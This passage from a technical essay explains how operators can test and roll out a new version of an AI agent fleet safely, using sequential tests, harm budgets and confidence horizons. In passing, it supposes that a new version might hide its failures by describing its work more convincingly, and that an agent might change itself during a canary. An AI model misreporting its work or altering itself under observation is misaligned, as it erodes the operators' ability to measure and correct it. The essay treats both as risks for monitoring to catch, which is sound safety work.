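$$L = 1.5^{\,b} \times 0.5^{\,a}.$$

The ratio $L$ starts at 1 and reaches about 23 after 18 failures in B and 6 in A. The operator stops the comparison and withdraws B when $L$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 20.

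The threshold works because of what happens when the versions are equally safe. Each new failure is then equally likely to multiply $L$ by 1.5 or by 0.5, and the average of those two numbers is 1. $L$ rises and falls, but its expected value stays at 1, as a gambler's money does in a fair game, and no rule for when to stop can push the expected value above 1. Suppose the operator's rule is to stop when $L$ reaches 20, and the chance of this ever happening is $q$. The expected value at stopping is then at least $20q$. Since it can't exceed 1, $q$ is at most 1/20. In general, when the versions are equally safe,

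$$P(L_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha,$$

where $L_n$ is the ratio after $n$ failures.

The argument holds no matter when or how often the operator looks at the data. If B is actually safer than A, the average multiplier is below 1 and false alarms are even rarer.

The guarantee covers only errors caused by chance. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors vaccinated people for adverse events, chose Wald's test for its weekly checks. In early trials of the method, an older childhood vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, which contradicted earlier studies. The team then found strong trends over time in the recorded seizure rates, which Wald's test had not protected them from. The trends were most likely due to improved data collection.

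### How many failures it takes

Wald also gave a simple approximation for how long the test lasts. If B really is three times worse and runs on half the fleet, each failure raises the logarithm of $L$ by an average of

$$0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.131.$$

The logarithm has to reach $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.131 gives about 23 failures, 17 of them in B. The fleet has 200 failures a day at this split, so the alarm goes off in under 3 hours. A third of B's failures would have happened under A anyway, so B causes about 11.5 extra failures.

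The same calculation works for other shares.

| B's share of the fleet | Failures before the alarm | Of these, in B | Time | Extra failures caused by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 17 | 2.7 hours | 11.5 |
| 10% | 32 | 8 | 6.5 hours | 5.4 |
| 1% | 240 | 7 | 2.4 days | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 2,320 | 7 | 23 days | 4.6 |

Giving B a smaller share reduces harm but lengthens the test, and the reductions in harm soon become negligible. Cutting B's share from 50% to 10% halves the harm and adds about four hours, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% barely reduces the harm and adds three weeks. At small shares, the operator already knows A's failure rate very well and is waiting only for failures in B. The test needs about seven of them, however slowly they arrive. The next section explains how to choose the share at each stage.

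The number of failures needed depends on the ratio of the two versions' failure rates, not on how rare failures are. If both versions failed a hundred times less often, an operator with the fleet split evenly would still need about 23 failures, but collecting them would take 11 days.

The test takes longer when B is only slightly worse than A. If B failed 1.5 times as often as A, a test tuned to that ratio would need about 149 failures at an even split and would take a little over a day. If B failed only 10% more often, the test would need about 2,640 failures and take 25 days. B would cause about 30 extra failures in the first case and 126 in the second, compared with 11.5 when it is three times worse. A slightly worse version does more harm than a much worse one because it takes so much longer to detect, so the test limits false alarms but does not limit harm.

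These figures are approximate. They assume that the operator has guessed the ratio correctly, and they ignore overshoot. $L$ moves in jumps, so it usually lands somewhat above 20. Allowing for this adds a failure or two at an even split and roughly one failure in B at a 1% split.

These figures are also averages, and individual tests vary widely. Zhao and colleagues fitted a formula to simulations of their sequential test, which implies that being 90% sure of detecting a difference takes about 2.2 times the average sample. If the same multiple held here, the operator would have to allow for 50 failures at an even split, with 25 extra failures caused by B.

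Finally, the calculation treats failures as independent. If one agent running B repeats the same mistake on ten tasks, all ten failures count against B, $L$ rises by a factor of 58, and the operator withdraws B because of a single faulty agent. To correct for such repeats, Zhao and colleagues divide users at random into ten groups and recalculate the average with each group left out in turn, which shows how much the results really vary. When they tested a week of Uber data every hour, this kept false alarms below 5%. An operator could instead use a cruder method and count only each agent's first failure. Neither method handles a trigger that affects many agents at once, which a later section covers.

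### When nobody knows how much worse B might be

Wald's test can miss a real increase in failures if the operator guesses the ratio wrongly. Suppose the operator tests for a threefold increase, but B fails only 1.5 times as often as A. Three in five failures then occur in B, the logarithm of $L$ falls by an average of 0.034 with each failure, and more than half the time the test never raises an alarm.

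A mixture test avoids the guess. The operator calculates $L$ for every possible value of $\theta$ and takes a weighted average, with weights $w$ fixed in advance:

$$M_n = \int L_n(\theta)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

When the versions are equally safe, each $L_n(\theta)$ has an expected value of 1, so their average does too, and the threshold of $1/\alpha$ still works. With B on half the fleet and equal weight on every $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the version of the test used by Lindon and Malek becomes

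$$M_n = \frac{2^{n}\,a!\,b!}{(n+1)!}, \qquad n = a + b.$$

If three quarters of the failures fall in B, $M_n$ passes 20 after about 37 failures, compared with 24 for the test that assumes the right ratio. If three fifths fall in B, it takes about 280 failures. That is slow, but Lindon and Malek prove that any real difference eventually triggers the alarm. An alarm can also mean that B is safer than A, and the operator can tell from the counts which version is safer.

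The operator can speed the test up by giving more weight to plausible differences between versions, and the weights don't have to be exact. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, the average test ran less than 5% longer when the spread of the weights was wrong by a factor of 10, and twice as long when it was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

An operator may also want to know how much worse B is. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a confidence sequence as a series of confidence intervals that is valid at all times at once. The operator can build one by keeping every ratio of failure rates that the mixture test has not yet rejected. A typical day with B on half the fleet would produce 150 failures in B and 50 in A. The 95% confidence sequence would then put B's failure rate at between 1.8 and 5.3 times A's. An ordinary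 95% interval would run from 2.2 to 4.1, but it would be valid only for a single planned look.

Confidence sequences can also expose a bad assumption. Lindon and Malek analysed a test of two sign-up pages at a large streaming company. They first assumed that each page's success rate was constant, but eventually the intervals had no value in common, which should almost never happen if the assumption is true. When they assumed only that the ratio of the two rates was constant, the problem disappeared and they could pick a winner in about one week instead of nine. They also apply the test to the number of units in each group. For a fleet of agents, that could reveal a routing fault early, provided the logs record which version actually ran.

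### Compared with a test of fixed length

A fixed-length test can be as fast as Wald's test. An operator who knew that a bad version would fail exactly three times as often could wait for 23 failures at an even split and withdraw B if 16 or more fell in B. This test has a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and catches a bad B 80% of the time. Wald's test also takes about 23 failures on average, but it always catches a bad B eventually. To catch a bad B 99% of the time, a fixed-length test would need about 54 failures.

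The sequential test has a much larger advantage when B is worse than the operator planned for. Suppose the operator plans a fixed-length test with an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The test needs about 152 failures, which the operator expects to take 1.2 days. If B is three times worse, it causes about 120 extra failures in that time. Wald's test, tuned to the same 50% increase, would stop after about 37 failures and four and a half hours, by which point B would have caused 18 or 19 extra failures. Johari and colleagues prove more generally that, averaged over a range of possible differences, a mixture test can be about as likely to detect a difference as a fixed-length test while using a much smaller sample on average. Their proof assumes normally distributed data and a very strict false-alarm rate.

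Netflix has found bad releases this way within seconds. One release delayed the start of playback, and Lindon and colleagues' sequential test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. Another stopped some films from starting at all, and the test detected that after 11 seconds. They estimate that the company's existing fixed-length tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. Lindon and Malek describe a bug that affected about 60% of devices and took less than a second to detect.

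An operator of agents should expect slower detection. Netflix found the playback failures by counting successful starts, which are very common and fell sharply. In the running example, successful tasks fall only from 99.99% to 99.97%, so the operator has to wait for failures, and 23 of them take nearly three hours to accumulate even with half the fleet on B. Small differences are slow to find on busy services too. Zhao and colleagues added an artificial change of about 5% to real Uber data and simulated rollouts that started with 1% of users. Detection took 44 to 58 hours on average, depending on how they increased that share.

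A fixed-length test has a clear end, but a test with only an upper threshold will probably run forever if B is safe. Wald solved this by adding a lower threshold. In the running example, the operator could clear B when $L$ falls to 1/20, which takes about 21 failures, or 5 hours, if B is as safe as A. The operator would then have at most a 5% chance of clearing a B that is three times worse, but would often clear one that is 50% worse. In Lindon and colleagues' method, the developer names the largest difference that doesn't matter and ends the test once the confidence sequence excludes anything larger. Without such a rule, the absence of an alarm may mean only that the sample is too small, as Zhao and colleagues warn.

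### What early stopping costs

A test that stops early tends to overestimate the difference between versions. In the running example, where B's true failure rate is three times A's, the earliest possible alarm comes after 8 failures in B and none in A. With one failure in A, the alarm takes 10 in B, with three it takes 13, and with five it takes 16. Every alarm before the 24th failure therefore overstates the ratio.

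The effect is well known in medicine. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and looked at those that stopped because the treatment seemed to work. The true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the reduction observed. Keeping the exaggeration below five percentage points took about 250 events, such as heart attacks or strokes. A test that stops after 23 failures has less than a tenth as many.

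Real trials show a similar gap. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit and estimation of treatment effects* (2010) compares trials that stopped early with completed trials on the same questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones, so the treatments looked considerably better. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. Some of it may come from the method of comparison, because trials that happen to overestimate the benefit are more likely to stop early, and those that reach completion may therefore slightly underestimate it. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that when an experimenter cuts a sequential test short before it has raised an alarm, the estimate is too low on average. An operator who ends a test on Friday because nothing has happened will therefore tend to underestimate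 how bad B is.

The exaggeration matters little if the operator withdraws B, because the estimate usually has the right direction. In the simulations by Liu and Garrison, fewer than 1% of the trials that stopped for benefit had tested a harmful treatment. It matters more if the operator uses the estimate to calculate how many customers B has harmed, or stops early to release B because it looks safer. In either case, the operator should report the confidence sequence, which remains valid after early stopping, rather than the ratio alone.

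Slow harms follow the same pattern. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* notes that those who stop a trial early for benefit have to consider whether they will still learn enough about late adverse events. Missing such harms matters a great deal if the operator releases B, but little if it withdraws B. An operator can therefore stop the test quickly when B does badly and still require a soak period before releasing B when it does well.

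### Late and revised reports

The calculations so far assume that the operator learns of each failure at once. But a customer may not discover a wrong refund until a day later, and B keeps running until then. On half the fleet, B causes 100 extra failures a day, so if every report arrives a day late, the total number of extra failures before the alarm rises from 11.5 to about 111. With B on 1% of the fleet, the total rises from 4.7 to 6.7. The smaller share causes less than half as much harm as the larger one when reports are instant, and about a seventeenth as much when they take a day. A slow rollback adds harm in the same way.

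The comparison stays fair if failures take equally long to discover in both versions. But if B's failures take longer to discover than A's, perhaps because B describes its work more convincingly, then early in the test, when the operator most needs to know how safe B is, B will look safer than it is.

Reports can also change after the operator has counted them. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, study this problem in vaccine monitoring, where later records may show that an adverse event happened outside the risk period or never happened at all. In one of their examples, all four events fall in the risk period, which has a probability of about 1.2% if the vaccine is safe. If one event turns out to belong to the comparison period, the probability of at least three falling in the risk period is 11%, which is too high to justify the alarm.

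The fleet comparison is just as sensitive to a single correction. With 18 failures in B and 6 in A, $L$ is about 23. If an engineer finds that one of B's failures happened under A, $L$ falls to about 8. Silva and Maro recommend deciding in advance how many such corrections to allow for and setting stricter thresholds to match. In the running example with an even split, allowing for one failure to be moved from B to A raises the threshold from 20 to 60. The alarm then takes about 31 failures instead of 23, and B causes about 16 extra failures instead of 11.5.

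## The case for raising the share in steps under a harm budget

Li and colleagues start from the harm budget because a sequential test does not limit harm. The operator gives B a share small enough that the harm is unlikely to exceed the budget, and recalculates the share after each stage.

Li and colleagues want the new version, B, to reach half the fleet as fast as the budget allows, because if B is better, a slow release keeps more of the fleet on the worse version for longer. LinkedIn's *SQR* (2018) had already offered a statistical procedure for balancing the speed, quality and risk of a test. They add a single harm budget for the whole release, so harm in one stage reduces what is left for the next.

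### Dividing the risk among the stages

As before, the total extra harm $X$ may exceed the budget $H$ with probability at most $\delta$. Li and colleagues call this probability the risk of ruin. In their main theorem, the operator divides this risk among the stages by giving each stage $t$ its own tolerance $\Delta_t$. The operator then makes B's share small enough that, if the total is still within the budget when the stage begins, the chance that it exceeds the budget by the end of the stage is at most $\Delta_t$.

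The chance of staying within the budget is then at least $1-\Delta_1$ after one stage and at least $(1-\Delta_1)(1-\Delta_2)$ after two. After $T$ stages,

$$P(X > H) \le 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\Delta_t),$$

and the operator chooses the tolerances so that the right-hand side is no larger than $\delta$. For an overall risk of 5% across ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.51%. An operator who doesn't know how many stages there will be can use tolerances that shrink quickly, such as 3.1%, 0.8%, 0.3% and so on, which together never exceed 5%. The operator can also hold part of the budget back by setting a lower limit in the early stages.

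This part of the argument holds regardless of how failures arise. But the operator needs a model of the failures to calculate the chance of exceeding the harm budget in each stage.

### From one stage's results to the next stage's size

Li and colleagues use a normal model. Each version has an unknown average number of failures per unit, and the operator states a prior for it, which is a normal distribution describing what the operator believes before the test. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the prior's mean and standard deviation, and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance between units on version $v$. After $M_v$ units on that version have had $S_v$ failures in total, the updated belief, or posterior, has mean and variance

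$$\hat\mu_v = \frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + S_v/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + M_v/\sigma_v^2}, \qquad s_v^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + M_v/\sigma_v^2}.$$

The prior dominates at first and counts for little once the data accumulate.

As no unit shows both outcomes, the algorithm has to infer from A's own units how many failures B's units would have had under A. If $M$ units have already had B and $m$ more are about to get it, the predicted total harm has mean $S_B + m\hat\mu_B - (M+m)\hat\mu_A$ and variance

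$$V(m) = m^2 s_B^2 + m\,\sigma_B^2 + (M+m)^2 s_A^2 + (M+m)\,\sigma_A^2 .$$

The squared terms come from uncertainty about the true averages. If the operator has underestimated B's failure rate, the error affects every unit in the same direction. The other terms come from chance variation between individual units, which partly cancels out. Doubling the number of units in the first stage doubles the typical error from uncertain averages but raises the typical error from chance variation by only about 40%.

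To keep the risk at $\Delta_t$, the budget has to exceed the predicted mean by at least $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk. Write $K = H - S_B + M\hat\mu_A$ for the estimated remaining budget and $D = \hat\mu_B - \hat\mu_A$ for the estimated extra harm per unit. The largest allowable stage then solves

$$(K - mD)^2 = z^2\,V(m).$$

This is a quadratic equation in $m$, so the operator can solve it directly instead of simulating thousands of rare overspends. Squaring can introduce a false solution, so the algorithm checks each root against the original condition. It takes the largest root that passes, up to half the units, and sets B's share to zero if the budget has run out.

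### Two stages in the fleet

A simplified first stage in the running example needs only one line of arithmetic. Suppose the operator knows A's failure rate from long use. The prior for B's extra failure rate has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in 10,000, the harm budget is 30 extra failures, and the tolerance is 5%. Leaving out the luck of individual tasks, as Zhao and colleagues do in a similar rule, the largest first stage of $n$ tasks satisfies

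$$1.645 \times 0.0002 \times n = 30,$$

so $n$ is about 91,000 tasks, or 9% of the fleet for a day. Including the luck of individual tasks lowers this only to about 89,000. The real B would cause about 18 extra failures in 91,000 tasks, which is within the budget.

The size of the second stage depends on how many failures B has in the first. A would have had about 9.

| B's failures in the first stage | Excess over A's 9 | Tasks allowed in the second stage |
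|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | about 480,000 |
| 14 | 5 | about 160,000 |
| 18 | 9 | about 90,000 |
| 27 | 18 | about 20,000 |
| 33 | 24 | 0 |

A clean first stage raises B's share from 9% to 48%, mostly because it reduces uncertainty. The standard deviation of B's extra failure rate falls from 2 in 10,000 to about 0.3 in 10,000, so a very bad B is no longer plausible. If the first stage instead produces 27 failures, which is typical for the real B, B's share falls to 2% of the fleet in the next stage.

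The table allows a 5% risk at each stage, which limits the overall risk to 9.75% over two stages. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the operator would have to cut the first stage to about 77,000 tasks in a plan with two stages of equal risk, or to about 58,000 in a plan with ten.

In practice, a sequential test during the first stage would usually withdraw the real B within about seven hours, after five or six extra failures. The budget matters more when the test is slow, such as when B is only slightly worse or reports arrive late.

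The rule can also stop the test of a safe version. Suppose B is exactly as safe as A, looks exactly as safe, and runs on half the fleet. The operator still can't see what B's units would have done under A, and the uncertainty about the harm already done grows with the square root of the exposure. After about 1.66 million tasks under B, a little over three days, the operator can no longer be 95% sure that the total is below 30, and the rule stops the test. By then the two versions have had about 330 failures between them, enough to detect a 50% increase but far too few to detect a 10% increase. A small harm budget therefore also limits how small a difference the operator can expect to detect.

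### How the algorithm did in simulations

Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 tests, each with ten stages of 500 units, a harm budget of 500 and a 5% tolerance for exceeding it. When the average difference between the versions was constant, 1.22% of the tests exceeded the budget. The rate hardly changed when they departed from the normal model: it was 1.30% for yes-or-no outcomes, 1.24% for outcomes with more extreme values, and 1.52% when each unit's two potential outcomes were strongly correlated. The algorithm therefore took only about a quarter of the risk it was allowed, which is reassuring about safety, but a faster schedule could have reached an even split sooner.

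In a fifth case, the new version started out equal to the old one and got worse by the same amount at every stage. The tests then exceeded the harm budget 18.28% of the time. The algorithm predicts the next stage from the average of past stages, so it underestimates a harm that keeps growing. An agent that stores notes from earlier tasks could get steadily worse like this if its mistakes accumulate in memory.

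In another simulation, the new version began worse than the old one and improved at each stage, as a product might if engineers fixed it during the release. With a small budget, the new version sometimes never reached half the units. Holding back budget or tolerance in the early stages sped up the release, because more was left when the version became good.

The test on real data gives weaker evidence. LinkedIn supplied summary figures from a six-stage release, and Li and colleagues simulated individual users from them. With a budget of 1,500, a tolerance of 1% and some budget held back, the algorithm produced a schedule close to the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement. But the new version was equal to or slightly better than the old one at every stage. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can release a harmless version at a reasonable speed, but gives little evidence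 of how well it contains a harmful one.

### Other ways to set a budget

Zhao and colleagues compared their budget rule with simpler ramps. They set a limit on total loss, accepted a 10% chance of exceeding it, and ran each ramp 200 times on data with an artificial fault of about 5%. They also ran each ramp on data without a fault to see how long a harmless version would take to reach everyone. Their "power-based" ramp is designed to collect enough data to detect a difference of a chosen size.

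| Ramp | Runs over the limit, simulated data | Runs over the limit, Uber data | Hours to full release if harmless, Uber data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1, 5, 20, 50% | 5% | 12% | 67 |
| Fixed: 1, 10, 20, 50% | 9% | 22% | 63 |
| Power-based | 7% | 14% | 60 |
| Budget rule | 10% | 12% | 52 |

The budget rule came closest to the intended 10%, but the slower fixed ramp did as well on Uber's data and better on the simulated data. 200 runs are too few to distinguish 12% from 14%. The budget rule's advantage was releasing a harmless version 15 hours sooner than the slower fixed ramp for about the same risk. Unlike Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues apply the full tolerance again at each stage, which could push the overall risk above the stated level. They also suggest setting the loss limit high enough for the test to detect the difference of interest, which is convenient but bases the acceptable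 harm on what the test needs.

A simpler option is to count losses and stop when the budget is used up. *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget* (Si, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) analyses a test that ends when the new versions' cumulative result falls a set amount below what the current version would have produced. It assumes that the operator knows the current version's average. In the fleet, the operator would subtract 1 failure per 10,000 tasks from B's count and stop when the remainder reached 30, which would take about 150,000 tasks. But if harder tasks raised both versions' failure rates by half, a B that was no worse than the current version would appear to cause 25 extra failures a day on half the fleet, and the operator would stop it on the second day.

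Si and colleagues also ask how to divide a test among several candidates. When the candidates' results are equally variable, the best division gives the leading candidate at least as large a share as it would get without a harm budget. Testing the weaker candidates uses up the budget and can end the test before the operator has identified the best one.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, 2021) look for every option that fails more often than a fixed standard allows. They define exposure as the number of times anyone uses an unsafe option, whether or not it fails. If the standard allows no failures, the operator can discard each option at its first failure, so an unsafe option with failure probability $p$ lasts for $1/p$ uses on average. If the standard allows some failures, the operator runs a one-sided version of Wald's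 test on each option, and the expected exposure is still finite. By contrast, when the goal is to find the best option, the expected loss from trying inferior ones grows without limit.

Suppose the standard is 2 failures in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 1 in 10,000 counts as clearly safe, and the test has a 5% chance of discarding a clearly safe version. Under the bound, an unsafe version would run for an average of no more than about 78,000 tasks before being discarded. The real B would last about 28,000 tasks and cause five or six extra failures. An operator can find unsafe versions faster by accepting a higher chance of discarding safe ones. The test gives no guarantee for versions with failure rates between 1 and 2 in 10,000.

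These limits apply to the average, and discarding a version at its first failure is less safe for a fleet than it sounds. A version that deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks would run for 100,000 tasks on average before anyone noticed. With thousands of agents working in parallel, it could cause a second deletion before the operator withdrew it.

### Fixed steps

Many operators use a fixed schedule instead. GrowthBook's *Safe Rollouts*, the documentation of a commercial testing tool, gives a default schedule of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. At each step the tool compares the new version with a control group of equal size, and it rolls back the new version automatically if a sequential test finds that an important measure has got worse.

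Suppose the fleet follows this schedule with one day per step, so that B handles 10,000 tasks on the first day and 50,000 on the second. Because the control group is as small as B's, the alarm goes off only after about 23 failures, 17 of them in B. This happens near the end of the second day, after 11 or 12 extra failures. Comparing B with all of A's units would roughly halve the harm. Zhao and colleagues explain that the groups are equal to avoid the bias that comes from changing shares. Comparing the versions within each day would also avoid this bias, without discarding most of A's data.

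If nothing triggered a rollback, B would cause 32 extra failures by the end of the third day and 182 by the end of the fifth. The fixed schedule gives B fewer tasks than the budget rule at first, 10,000 against 91,000, but then increases B's share whether or not the evidence justifies it.

GrowthBook advises operators to release the new version if the results are still inconclusive at the end, because there is no clear evidence of harm. This is risky advice for an operator of agents. A version that failed 10% more often than A would almost certainly get through the five days, causing only about 9 extra failures, but after release it would cause 10 extra failures a day. GrowthBook also suggests a longer experiment for operators who are less certain about a change. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a fixed schedule, which is transparent and, in their view, safe enough for most business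 uses.

### Why favouring the better version is not enough

Sending more traffic to whichever version is ahead, as bandits do, doesn't by itself respect a budget.

Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure*, prove this for rules that change the share smoothly. In a typical rule, the probability of assigning the worse option depends on the estimated difference between the two. As the data accumulate, the estimate settles at the true difference $d$ and the probability settles at

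$$\Phi(-d/c) > 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ sets how much randomness the rule keeps. A smaller $c$ lowers the worse option's share but never removes it. If $c$ were half the true difference, B would keep 2.3% of the fleet's tasks indefinitely. That is about 4.6 extra failures a day, so the budget of 30 would be gone in less than a week.

Exposure stays bounded only if the worse option's share falls to zero. One remedy is to reduce $c$ as evidence accumulates. If $c$ falls fast enough, total exposure is finite. If it falls more slowly, the total keeps growing at a decreasing rate and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. A stricter rule always gives the next unit to the option with the better average so far. The less-used option then receives a finite number of units, but after an unlucky start that option could be the better one. Kundu and colleagues also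 point out that such assignments are predictable, which can bias a clinical trial because doctors can change whom they enrol. Predictability matters less for an operator whose software makes the assignments.

Li and colleagues tried a bandit algorithm that sets the new version's share from the probability that the new version is better. Depending on a tuning parameter, it either started too aggressively or increased the share too slowly, and it did not keep harm within the budget. Its calculation does not include the harm the test has already done.

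### What the guarantee depends on

The size of the first stage depends largely on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 20 in 10,000 instead of 2, the first stage would shrink from 91,000 tasks to 9,100. If B failed in 1 task in 100, which is almost impossible under the original prior, a full first stage of 91,000 tasks would cause about 900 extra failures.

With a prior that allows for such disasters, the task limit can depend heavily on small changes in their assumed probability. Suppose the operator gives a 4% chance to B failing in 1 task in 100 and keeps the original prior for the rest. That chance is within the 5% tolerance, so the rule allows about 65,000 tasks. At 6%, it exceeds the tolerance, and the limit drops to about 3,000. A difference of two percentage points, which no operator could justify from past releases, cuts the first stage by a factor of more than 20. It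 would be hard to defend either number to a customer. An additional cap on exposure in the first stage offers protection with little downside.

Li and colleagues describe an extension that replaces the normal model with an inequality valid for any distribution with a given mean and variance. In the fleet, this would lower the first stage from 91,000 tasks to about 34,000. The extension protects the operator if the distribution isn't normal, but the operator still has to get the variance right, and Li and colleagues report only preliminary simulations.

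The posterior pools each version's results across stages, so it can be biased when the shares change and performance varies over time. In the LinkedIn release, the average outcome under both versions fell by 38% between the third and fourth stages.

The operator also has to learn of failures before choosing the next stage. Suppose the real B has 27 failures in the first stage but the operator learns of only 9 in time, while A's reports are complete. B then looks as safe as A, so the rule allows 480,000 more tasks, and the total reaches about 114 extra failures, nearly four times the budget. In Castellano and colleagues' extension to sequences of actions, the bound on the time needed to find every unsafe action also grows with the delay between an action and its damage.

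The operator has to be able to add up the harm. The budget is a net figure, so if B prevents 40 failures for some customers and causes 60 for others, it uses up only 20. A version that does better than A in the first stage increases the budget for later stages. Offsetting failures this way may be reasonable for wrong refunds, but few people would accept it for wrong drug doses. The extension lets the operator define harm differently, for instance as the worst effect across several measures.

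Finally, the calculation assumes that units fail independently and do not affect one another, and later sections examine both assumptions.

### Repaired versions, repeated releases and the last step

Engineers often want to fix B when a stage goes badly. Li and colleagues say their algorithm can handle changes during the test, and they suggest reserving budget for them. Lonkar is stricter, saying that an agent must not change itself during a canary, because the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the earlier checks, and that each changed version counts as a new candidate. The two views are compatible if the operator still counts earlier harm against the budget but discards the evidence of safety gathered before the change. After 18 extra failures, 12 remain in the budget. If the operator starts again from the original prior, those 12 allow about 36,000 tasks under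 the repaired version.

A budget for each release does not limit harm over a year. If twelve independent releases each have up to a 5% chance of exceeding their budget, the chance that at least one does is up to 46%. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) plans a series of updates under one budget, which limits the expected number of updates that turn out worse than the version they replace. It finds that clear improvements justify earlier and more frequent updates, while noisy ones require longer waits or more of the budget. This budget counts bad updates but not how bad each one is, so an operator of agents would still need a limit on harm within each release.

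The last step, from half the fleet to all of it, falls outside the budget rules of both Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. It is also the largest step, and it removes the control group. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) simulates gradually replacing one learning algorithm with another when the two share data. The new algorithm did better than the old one at every share. But the total loss rose sharply once the new algorithm had about 96% of the traffic, so an operator who stopped measuring at 50% would have had no warning of the rise.

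## The case for one version at a time, extended on its safety record

Once B runs on the whole fleet, the operator has no control group and can judge B only by its own record. Many safety decisions are made without a control group. A regulator deciding whether a new kind of vehicle may stay on the road for another year may have no earlier version to compare it with, and knowing that it is safer than a dangerous one would not be enough to decide. Comparing versions also requires some failures to happen first. When B has a small share of the fleet, the sequential test described earlier raises an alarm after about seven failures in B, which an operator can perhaps accept if the failures are wrong refunds, but not if they are deaths.

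Bishop and colleagues ask instead how much further a version can run, given how much it has already run without a mishap. In what they call "confidence bootstrapping", some initial confidence justifies a little operation, a clean record from that operation justifies more, and so on. Nobody compares B's period with A's, so this is not a one-after-another comparison.

The method is no use for the ordinary harmful failures in the running example, because A has 100 a day and the real B has a 95% chance of at least one in its first 10,000 tasks. But the same operator may also worry about a much rarer failure, such as an agent permanently deleting a customer's database. Suppose a short piece of conventional code checks every command and blocks any that would do this, and the operator is 92% confident that the check has no gaps. For this fleet, a mishap is a deletion that gets past the check.

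### From a clean record to a forecast

Let $P$ be the probability, before operation starts, that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap. With probability $1-P$ it has such a fault, and each task then has some unknown chance $q$ of causing a mishap. The model treats tasks as independent and $q$ as constant.

Ordinary Bayesian inference would need a full set of probabilities for $q$, which nobody can justify for a new system. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs that an assessor can defend, in this case $P$ alone. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic forecast.

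Suppose the system has done $T$ tasks without a mishap and the operator wants it to do $kT$ more. For a fault with a particular $q$, the chance of a clean past is $x = (1-q)^T$, and the chance that past and future are both clean is $x^{k+1}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean future given the clean past is

$$\frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P + (1-P)\,x}.$$

If $q$ could take several values, the numerator and denominator of this fraction would each be an average over those values, so the result could never be lower than the lowest fraction for a single value. The least favourable prior therefore puts all the doubt on one value of $q$, which the operator finds by minimising the fraction over $x$ between 0 and 1.

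With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the fraction simplifies to $(9 + x^6)/(9 + x)$. It is smallest at $x \approx 0.69$, where it equals about 9.11/9.69, or 0.94. The system therefore has at least a 94% chance of getting through five times its past operation without a mishap.

The worst fault is a moderately dangerous one. A much more dangerous fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a much milder one would probably cause none in the next $5T$ tasks. If the worst fault exists, it had a 31% chance of causing a mishap in the past and has an 84% chance of causing one in the next $5T$ tasks. The clean record lowers the probability that it exists from 10% to only about 7.1%, which leaves a 6% risk of a mishap (84% of 7.1%).

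The confidence horizon is how much further operation is allowed. For a 95% chance of no mishap, a $P$ of 0.92 gives a horizon of five times the record. Suppose B runs on 1% of the fleet's agents for six days without deleting a database. Its record is then 60,000 tasks, so its horizon is 300,000 tasks.

### Why growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of operation, so how many days it lasts depends on how many units share it. The same 100 agents would take 30 days to do 300,000 tasks. A tenth of the fleet would take three days, and the whole fleet about seven hours.

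For a fleet of constant size, five times the record means five times the elapsed time. Two clean months of a pilot would support the remaining ten months of a one-year trial. If new vehicles instead join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After time $t$, the horizon $h$ runs out when total operation reaches $k+1$ times its present level:

$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2, \qquad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t.$$

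For $k = 5$, $h$ is about 1.45$t$. A clean year of production supports roughly another year and a half at the same pace, whatever that pace is.

Increasing production shortens the horizon at once. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a fleet has grown steadily for five years and has a horizon of 7.2 years. The horizon falls to 5.8 years if production doubles and to 4.5 years if it quadruples. If no mishap occurs after the fourfold increase, the horizon returns to 7.2 years by the eighth year.

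The drop is larger when a small pilot moves into production. In another of their examples, five industrial vehicles run for two years, which gives 120 vehicle-months of clean operation and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for those five vehicles. When the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it from falling below 15.4 months.

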